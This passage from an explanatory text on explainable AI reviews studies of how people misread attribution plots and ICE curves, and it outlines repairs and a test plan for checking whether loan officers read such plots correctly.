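| What happened in a session | Survey question | Right answer | Answer that fits the misreading |
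|---|---|---|---|
| Someone took row order for importance | These two plots have the same bars in a different order. In which one did the balance affect the score more? | The same in both | The one with the balance at the top |
| Someone took a bar for a probability | The bar for the missing assessment is 30. What is the chance of collection? | The plot does not show this | 30 per cent |
| Someone took a bar for the effect of a change | The balance has a bar to the right of zero. Would a higher balance raise the score? | The plot does not show this | Yes |
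| Everyone found the longest bar | Which feature has the largest attribution? | The missing assessment | None |

The right answer depends on what the plot contains. If the bank's plot also showed the score of 90, people could read the predicted chance of collection from it, and "The plot does not show this" would be the wrong answer.

"The plot does not show this" and "I don't know" should be separate options, because only the first is a claim about the plot that can be right or wrong. If they were combined, someone who was lost would get the mark along with someone who understood the plot's limits.

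Guessing can also look like a misreading. Someone guessing among four options will pick the answer that fits a given misreading a quarter of the time. If the survey has three questions about that misreading, each with different numbers, a guesser will pick the matching answer in all three only one time in 64.

Before sending out the survey, researchers should listen to a few people think aloud while they answer it. *Tell Us What You Really Think* applied this check to a verbal reasoning test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer that people are supposed to avoid by reflecting. Most of the correct answers involved reflection, but some did not, and a few people reflected and still chose the tempting answer. Answers to a survey about plots could also fail to reflect how people read the plots. Someone might choose "The plot does not show this" because the word "chance" put them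 off, or answer "30 per cent" because they skimmed the question.

A survey can't reveal errors that its writers haven't thought of. If many people choose an option included only as filler, the best response is to go back and interview some of them.

### From transcripts to a model of readers

Researchers can also use transcripts to build a computer model of how people use a plot. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, recorded 20 undergraduates thinking aloud while they tried to predict an AI's output, such as whether it would classify a wine as type 1 or type 2. The students saw five features of each wine. Depending on the session, they saw no explanation, *importance* bars that showed only how strongly features supported the prediction, or *attribution* bars that also showed which type each feature favoured.

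Two of the researchers labelled what the students said, grouped the labels into strategies and merged those that were similar. The third then reviewed the result. They ended up with four strategies:

- **Sensitive features:** pick a few features that seem to matter in general, and recall earlier wines with similar values.
- **Salient features:** do the same with the features that have the longest bars for this wine.
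- **Attribution sum:** add up the influences towards each type and choose the larger total.
- **Importance patterns:** look for patterns in the bars and ignore the wine's actual values.

The last strategy is a misuse of the plot. One student thought a wine was type 1 whenever vinegar taint had a longer bar than alcohol. But the length of a bar depends on the wine's values, so comparing bars without those values is unreliable. The first strategy is to ignore the explanation altogether, which some students resorted to after the bars confused them.

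Bin Rawshan and colleagues turned each strategy into a small program with a limited memory. For the strategies that rely on earlier cases, a remembered case counts for more if it is similar and recent. Its weight is

$$\frac{e^{-\alpha d}}{\sqrt{t}}$$

where *d* is how far its values are from those of the new case, *t* is the time since the person saw it, and *α* is how much the person cares about differences. The program forgets cases that are too old. Suppose it remembers two equally similar wines, a type 1 from one time step ago and a type 2 from four steps ago. They have relative weights of 1 and 0.5, so the program gives type 1 a probability of two-thirds.

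The researchers then collected answers from 335 people online, using data about wine, income and forests. For each block of 18 answers, they worked out which strategy and settings fitted best. They also created simulated participants with similar settings. The table shows what percentage of the AI's outputs the people and the simulated participants predicted correctly.

| Explanation in training, and whether it was present in the test | Income: people / simulated | Forest: people / simulated | Wine: people / simulated |
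|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, present | 86 / 79 | 95 / 96 | 84 / 81 |
| Importance, present | 80 / 77 | 62 / 65 | 65 / 66 |
| Attribution, absent | 80 / 73 | 57 / 56 | 67 / 68 |
| Importance, absent | 74 / 69 | 59 / 58 | 69 / 69 |
| None | 68 / 61 | 58 / 56 | 61 / 65 |

The averages match well for forests and wine, where every gap is under 4 points. For income, the simulated participants did worse than people in all five conditions, by up to 8 points. Bin Rawshan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.988 between the two sets of results, but a correlation can be close to 1 even if the simulated results are always too low, because it only measures whether the two sets rise and fall together.

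A harder test is whether the model matches individual answers. With attribution bars, it gave the answer that a person actually chose a typical probability of 73 per cent. The best of three standard machine learning models gave it 65 per cent, and a coin toss would give it 50. With importance bars, the figures were 68 per cent for CoAX and 55 per cent for the best alternative. (These percentages are conversions of the study's "negative log-likelihood" scores.)

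However, CoAX has more settings to adjust, which can help a model fit almost anything better. The study also uses the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra settings; lower scores are better. With importance bars or no explanation, CoAX scored slightly better than the alternatives. With attribution bars it scored 25.7, worse than two of the alternatives, which scored 21.3 and 22.3, although the paper's table marks the CoAX score as the best.

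These results are also not strictly predictions, because the researchers chose each person's strategy and settings using the same answers they then compared with the model. A stricter test would fit the model to someone's first session and see how well it predicted the second.

When people saw importance bars, between 22 and 35 per cent of sessions best fitted the strategy that ignores the explanation, depending on the data. Misuse of importance patterns was rare, at 3 to 7 per cent. With attribution bars, the sessions fitted only the summing strategy, but that was the only strategy the 20 students had used with such bars. About 14 per cent of participants best fitted random guessing, and the researchers left them out of these comparisons.

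These percentages describe only people who passed the entry test. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 165 people, a third of everyone who started, because they failed the comprehension questions. If a study like this found that 10 per cent of the remaining 335 people misread the bars, and all 165 excluded people would have misread them too, the rate for the whole group would be about 40 per cent. Studies that screen participants should report what the excluded people got wrong.

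One screening question is worth copying. It accompanied a display with no explanation bars and asked participants to tick only statements "clearly shown by the interface". Two of the statements were about how little a feature influenced the prediction. The display didn't show this, so anyone who ticked them was drawing their own conclusion.

The main task can't detect that kind of error, because a person can predict the AI's output very well by adding up the attribution bars without knowing what they measure. The analyst in the invented transcript could have called the bars percentages, added them up and still usually got the right answer.

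## Changing the explanation and testing the change

A team that knows how people misread a plot can try to repair it. The table matches errors from the earlier sections with possible repairs. Only the last repair comes with a test of whether people read the plot better afterwards.

| Error | Possible repair | Tested on readers? |
|---|---|---|
| Taking row order for importance or time | Explain the order in the caption, or sort the rows by size | No |
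| Seeing values between two prefix lengths | Replace smooth lines with markers or bars | No |
| Taking a feature with no value yet for a stable one | Grey out its line until the value is known | No |
| Using only the last prefix | Show the over-time plot before the single-prediction plot | No |
| Judging the model from the dataset plot | Show the model's accuracy | No |
| Overlooking the option of doing nothing | List the available actions, including none | No |
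| Taking a bar for the effect of a change | Add what-if analysis | No |
| Expecting an explanation to hold for slightly different cases | Add an explanation card | No |
| Using a plot for a question it can't answer | Explain the limit, then supply a suitable explanation | Yes |

### What the process analysts asked for

Most of these repairs come from Rizzi and colleagues, who asked their eight analysts at the end of each session how to improve the plots. The repairs are suggestions, and the researchers say others should check them with different decision-makers and tasks.

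How to fix misreadings of row order is partly guesswork. Rizzi and colleagues recommend more text about what the plots mean, but they don't specifically suggest explaining the order. The obvious addition would be a sentence such as "The order of the rows has no meaning." Sorting the rows by size might work better for people who skip the text, but it would help only those who think the order shows importance, not those who think it shows time.

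BF2 objected to the smooth lines on the over-time plot because "there is no 1.5 event". Markers or bars would solve that. BM2 had a similar complaint about the dataset plot, where a line joined the case counts for neighbouring values, although there is nothing between "assessment done" and "no assessment".

Greying out a line would show readers when a feature has no value yet. It wouldn't help with a feature that has a value but makes no difference to the prediction. That feature's line would be at zero in full colour, and an analyst could still call it stable.

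Seven of the eight analysts wanted to know what actions were available. Rizzi and colleagues suggest showing them examples of what staff did in similar cases, alongside the option of doing nothing. But the examples could pass on bad habits. If staff at the bank usually skip the risk assessment when heirs are in dispute, a list of past actions will make skipping it look normal.

Four analysts, three of them with expertise in prediction, asked for what-if analysis, which could either look up similar cases that have already finished or simulate the chosen action. Suppose the bank's analyst changes "no assessment" to "assessment done", and the score falls from 90 to 60. This shows how the classifier responds to the change, which the bars couldn't show, but it doesn't show what an actual assessment would do. In the earlier example where disputes between heirs caused all the collections, the score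 would fall in the same way even though the assessment would prevent none of them. Looking up similar cases has the same weakness if the software has no data on which estates were in dispute.

Rizzi and colleagues warn that what-if analysis can create an "illusion of control". They cite work by Davis and Kottemann in which users overestimated how much such analysis helped them. An analyst who has just watched the score drop may be more confident about ordering the assessment than one who saw only the bars. To check for this, a team could ask people who have used the tool whether the assessment would keep the request out of collection, with "cannot tell from this" as the correct answer.

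The two groups of analysts need different kinds of text. Those with expertise only in process management struggled with the word "correlation" on the axis and needed a plainer label. Those with expertise in prediction tended not to read the captions, so Rizzi and colleagues suggest pop-ups that appear when someone uses part of the plot.

### A trial with 316 people

After the interviews, Xuan and colleagues built and tested a more ambitious fix, a chatbot called Explanation Navigator that addresses a misreading before showing another plot. If someone looking at an ICE curve asks which feature mattered most, the chatbot explains how the curve is made and why it can't rank features. It then adds a single-prediction plot, keeping the ICE curve on the screen, and explains why the new plot can answer the question.

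The design borrows from research on refutation texts, which describe a false belief, explain why it is wrong and give a correct alternative. Readers tend to give up a misconception more readily after reading such a text than after reading only the correct information.

The 316 participants were online recruits in the same credit-limit scenario as in the interviews. Half saw single-prediction plots and half saw ICE curves. Within each half, Xuan and colleagues assigned people at random to one of three groups of 51 to 54:

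- **Plot alone:** the plot came with a brief note about what it showed.
- **Limits explained:** a chatbot answered questions that the plot could settle. For other questions, it explained why the plot couldn't answer them and stopped there.
- **Full system:** the chatbot explained the limit and then supplied a suitable explanation.

Participants first studied the plots of two sample applicants, and those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot, and each question included "cannot tell from this explanation" as a possible answer.

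Four of the ten questions were in scope. Two were about the single-prediction plot and asked which two features had the biggest impact and whether a given feature had raised or lowered the score. The other two were about ICE curves and asked how the score would respond to a change in one feature and which single feature the applicant could change to reach a score of 50. Asking about a single feature avoids the mistake of adding up the effects of several changes. The remaining six were out of scope. The table shows the share of correct answers.

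| Group | Single-prediction plot, in scope | Single-prediction plot, out of scope | ICE curves, out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot alone | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Limits explained | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full system | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

In both out-of-scope columns, each group did significantly better than the one above it. For in-scope questions about the single-prediction plot, both chatbot groups did better than the group with the plot alone but didn't differ significantly from each other. With ICE curves, the full system raised the in-scope score by 13.4 points, from about 76 to about 89 per cent, judging by the overall scores.

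For the single-prediction plot, Xuan and colleagues report overall scores of 49.3 per cent with the plot alone and 76.0 per cent with the full system. With four questions in scope and six out of scope, the table's separate scores for the two types of question would give about 44 and 72 per cent. The separate scores are more useful anyway, because someone who answered "cannot tell" to every question would get 60 per cent overall, which is better than either group that had the plot alone.

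Such a habit can't explain the results. If people who had only the single-prediction plot had replaced a random 52 per cent of their answers with "cannot tell", their out-of-scope score would have risen from 28.7 to about 66 per cent, as it did with the full system. But their in-scope score would have fallen from 67.6 to about 32 per cent, whereas the actual in-scope score was higher with the full system.

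People may have learned a narrower habit of answering "cannot tell" whenever a question about the bars began with "if", without understanding why. This is harder to rule out because the chatbot was prepared for the kinds of question used in the test, and some of the sample questions in its instructions were close to the test questions.

### What the trial leaves open

The chatbot groups had more practice than the others, taking about 16 minutes on average compared with 10 for people who had the plot alone. Everyone knew the quiz would be about whether the chart gave enough information, but only the chatbot groups were told to find out what it could and couldn't show. Some of their advantage over the plot-only group may come from the extra study and the strong hint in their instructions. The two chatbot groups had the same instructions and differed by only half a minute on average, so comparing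 them is much fairer. The group with the full system scored 16 points higher than the other on out-of-scope questions about the single-prediction plot and 26 points higher on those about ICE curves.

The trial had no group whose chatbot supplied a suitable explanation without first explaining the limit. Xuan and colleagues left out such a group because that approach had failed in the interviews. The trial therefore shows that supplying a suitable explanation adds to the effect of explaining the limit. The evidence that people also need to hear about the limit comes mainly from nine interviews.

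Even with the full system, people got about two of the six out-of-scope questions wrong. The chatbot's mistakes may explain some of these errors. The researchers checked 100 of the questions people had asked it and found that the language model had chosen a suitable tool for 83.

People often asked the two chatbots for more than the plot could show. A language model classified 77.5 per cent of their questions as out of scope. The share would probably be lower at work, because the instructions encouraged people to explore the plot's limits.

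The participants were mostly lay people, and 71 per cent of them reported less than moderate familiarity with AI. They answered questions about Alex and another applicant but made no decisions about either, so the trial can't show whether better readings lead to better decisions. They also took the test within minutes of using the chatbot, so nobody knows how much they would have remembered a month later.

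### Written limits and training

An explanation card puts the limits in writing, so people see them without having to ask. Günther and colleagues designed one for a doctor with SHAP values, as discussed earlier, and another for a rejected loan applicant who receives a counterfactual explanation. The second card advises the applicant to open a savings account and increase their savings to 100 German marks. It adds that:

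- the advice stays valid as long as the savings are above 100 marks and the applicant doesn't open a checking account
- housing and other credits don't affect the prediction
- a change in something else, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, could alter the decision.

Without the card, an applicant might save the money, open a checking account to manage it, and be surprised by a second rejection.

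Günther and colleagues haven't tested either card on users and leave that to future work. They cite an earlier study that found people understand counterfactuals more easily when these cover a region of values instead of a single point.

Xuan and colleagues argue against listing every limit at the start, because readers would have to work out which ones matter to them. They prefer to explain a limit when someone asks a question that goes beyond it. Participants in the trial had to ask the chatbot at least ten questions, but without such a requirement people don't always ask. For example, an analyst who feels sure that the steepest curve belongs to the most important feature has no reason to ask anything.

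Text has the opposite problem, since it is always there but people may not read it. Even when they do, a short caption may not help much. In the trial, people with the plot alone had a note describing what the plot showed but not what was missing, and they still missed 71 per cent of the out-of-scope questions about the bars and 84 per cent of those about the curves. A fixed sentence such as "This chart does not show what would happen if a value changed" would take almost no effort to add. It might achieve much of what the second group's chatbot did, but the trial did not test this.

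Training is another option. Several studies in the earlier sections gave everyone a tutorial or a video, so we can't tell from them what difference the training made. The trial comes closer to testing this, because the chatbot was no longer available during the test. In effect, the chatbot groups had six or seven minutes of individual training, and the group with the plot alone had none.

### One plot or several

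Rizzi and colleagues favour a dashboard because their analysts combined plots. However, the lay readers Xuan and colleagues interviewed had a dashboard and tended to stick to one plot.

The two groups may have behaved more alike than this suggests, since both often used a second plot to confirm what they had concluded from the first. Rizzi and colleagues counted this as a strength, while Xuan and colleagues asked whether the first plot could support the conclusion.

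The plots were also different. For a single request, the bars in the single-prediction plot should match the last points on the over-time plot, so an analyst can check one against the other. The three explanations of Alex's score answer different questions, so a reader can't check them against each other in this way. The analysts' expertise may have helped too.

Neither study shows whether a dashboard helps, because neither compared people who had one with people who didn't. The closest to a direct comparison is Kaur's 2024 experiment, in which machine learning practitioners did no better with an interactive dashboard than with static plots of the same type of model.

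A team that wants a dashboard anyway should at least make sure its plots all explain the same case. Each plot could also be headed by a question, such as "Which features moved this score?" above the bars and "How would the score change with the balance?" above the ICE curve. These headings might stop people from using the curve to rank features, but they need testing too.

### Text beside the plot

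Some designers add written summaries to the bars in an explanation plot. *CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses transcripts of clinical interviews to predict whether a person is at high risk of psychosis. A standard SHAP plot would show a bar for each influential word here, but a word is hard to interpret without the sentence around it.

Fong and colleagues worked with clinicians to develop other formats. One is a bar chart of the average SHAP value within each symptom area, such as ideas of guilt. Another extracts the sentence that contributed most to a high-risk prediction. In the third, a language model writes a short narrative with a quotation from the interview. The researchers then asked 28 psychiatrists, psychologists and research assistants to rate each format's interpretability from 1 to 5.

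| Format | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bars for single words | 2.18 |
| Transcript coloured by SHAP value | 2.50 |
| Bars for symptom areas | 3.71 |
| One narrative | 4.08 |
| Several narratives | 4.21 |
| Key sentence | 4.25 |
| Bars for symptom areas with one narrative | 4.32 |

The experts clearly preferred the new formats to the two standard ones. The ranking among the top formats is much less meaningful, because the key sentence would have tied for first if two of the 28 experts had each given it one more point.

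Fong and colleagues report what the experts thought of the formats, not whether they read them correctly. The sample narrative describes a person who feels guilty every week and dwells on past problems, but it doesn't mention the classifier or its score. A clinician may find it easy to interpret because it resembles an ordinary case note, and may then mistake it for a summary of how ill the person is. The key sentence shows only what pushed the prediction furthest towards high risk, and leaves out what pushed the other way. The symptom bars show both directions, which is a better reason to keep them than a difference of a few hundredths in the ratings.

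Researchers could test how well clinicians read the explanations by asking which symptom area had lowered the predicted risk. They could also ask whether the prediction would change if the person felt less guilty, which clinicians cannot work out from any of these formats.

### Why ratings can't choose the design

People can prefer the explanation that helps them less. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), people looked at photographs of meals and decided whether the fat content was above a given percentage. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time, along with either four photographs of meals it had put in the same category or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. The 65 people who received explanations saw each type for half of the meals.

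| Result | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| People who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Right decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Right decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people made significantly better decisions with the similar meals than with the ingredient list. When the AI was right, the difference was small and not significant. A team that went by trust or preference would choose the ingredient list.

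In a second experiment, 183 people had to predict what the AI would decide instead of judging the meals themselves. This time they trusted the AI more when it showed them similar meals, and 62 per cent preferred that version, although their predictions were equally accurate with both. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the results differed because people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, but can judge a meal while barely looking at the explanation. The researchers got the same main results when they repeated both experiments.

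The experiments didn't use attribution plots, and they measured decisions and predictions rather than how people read the explanations. They still show that a high rating can't replace a test, and that ratings from one task may not apply to another.

In the Explanation Navigator trial, a repair that worked received a lower rating. Among people shown the single-prediction plot, those who had also heard about its limits recognised 21 percentage points more of the out-of-scope questions than those with the plot alone. They also rated the explanation as significantly less detailed. They were probably right, since they had just learned how much it left out, but a team that judged the repair by this rating would have dropped it.

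Ratings do help to show whether people will put up with a design. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using them alongside measures of performance.

### A test plan

Suppose a bank that scores loan applicants has found that its loan officers take a negative bar to mean "more would help". It wants to try a fixed sentence about what the bars don't show, and perhaps an ICE curve as well. It could compare three versions:

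- **A:** the present single-prediction plot and caption
- **B:** the same plot with the new sentence
- **C:** the plot, the sentence and an ICE curve

The participants should be loan officers who didn't take part in the earlier sessions, because those who did may have heard the right answers. The bank assigns each officer to a version at random and gives everyone the same time to study a few sample applicants. Equal time removes one of the doubts about the Explanation Navigator trial.

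All the officers then answer the same questions about new applicants, with only the plain plot on the screen. Group C no longer sees its ICE curve, so one answer key works for everybody. If the curve were still visible, the question "Would another account raise the score?" would be in scope for group C and out of scope for the others. The bank should report the in-scope and out-of-scope scores separately, and it should word some questions differently from the study materials to catch officers who have only memorised the right answers.

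Next, each group gets its own version back and makes decisions. The two loan applicants with negative bars from the earlier example would work well here, since another account would help the one with no accounts but not the one with three. The officer can recommend another account, advise against it, or pay a small fee for more information. The right decisions depend on the version:

| Version | Applicant with no accounts | Applicant with three accounts | What the misreading leads to |
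|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | Ask for more information | Ask for more information | Another account for both |
| C | Recommend another account | Advise against it | Another account for both |

Because the right decisions differ between groups, a higher pass rate in group C could mean only that its task was easier. The fairest way to compare all three groups is by the share of officers who recommend another account to both applicants. The bank should also look at how many officers in groups A and B ask for information about every applicant, even those whose plots already answer the question.

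The officers should work in silence during the test, though a few could explain their answers afterward. Buçinca and colleagues repeated their decision task with 11 people who thought aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, the reverse of the main experiment's result. The researchers suspect that talking made people pay more attention to the explanations. The reversal could also be because the 11 were mostly graduate students rather than online workers. Either way, think-aloud sessions may not show what people do at their desks.

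About a month later, the bank gives everyone the first set of questions again, with new applicants and no reminder of what they learned. It should compare the groups with each other, since all of them may have improved with practice. It should also check the first scores of people who don't come back, because if the most confused officers drop out, the average will rise even if nobody has learned anything.

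The number of officers limits how small a change the test can detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the misreading from 50 to 35 per cent of officers, the bank needs about 170 in each group. If it wants that many at the retest and expects a quarter to drop out, it should start with about 227 in each group. Few banks could spare so many. With 40 officers in total, it would do better to compare only two versions, and even then it could reliably detect only a very large fall, such as from 74 to 30 per cent. Finding "no significant difference" in such a small test wouldn't mean that the repair had failed.

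The bank should decide before the test what would count as success. It could reasonably require that fewer officers recommend another account to both applicants, that out-of-scope scores are still higher at the retest, and that in-scope scores don't fall. If out-of-scope scores rise but just as many officers recommend another account to both applicants, the officers have learned to answer the questions without changing the advice they would give.
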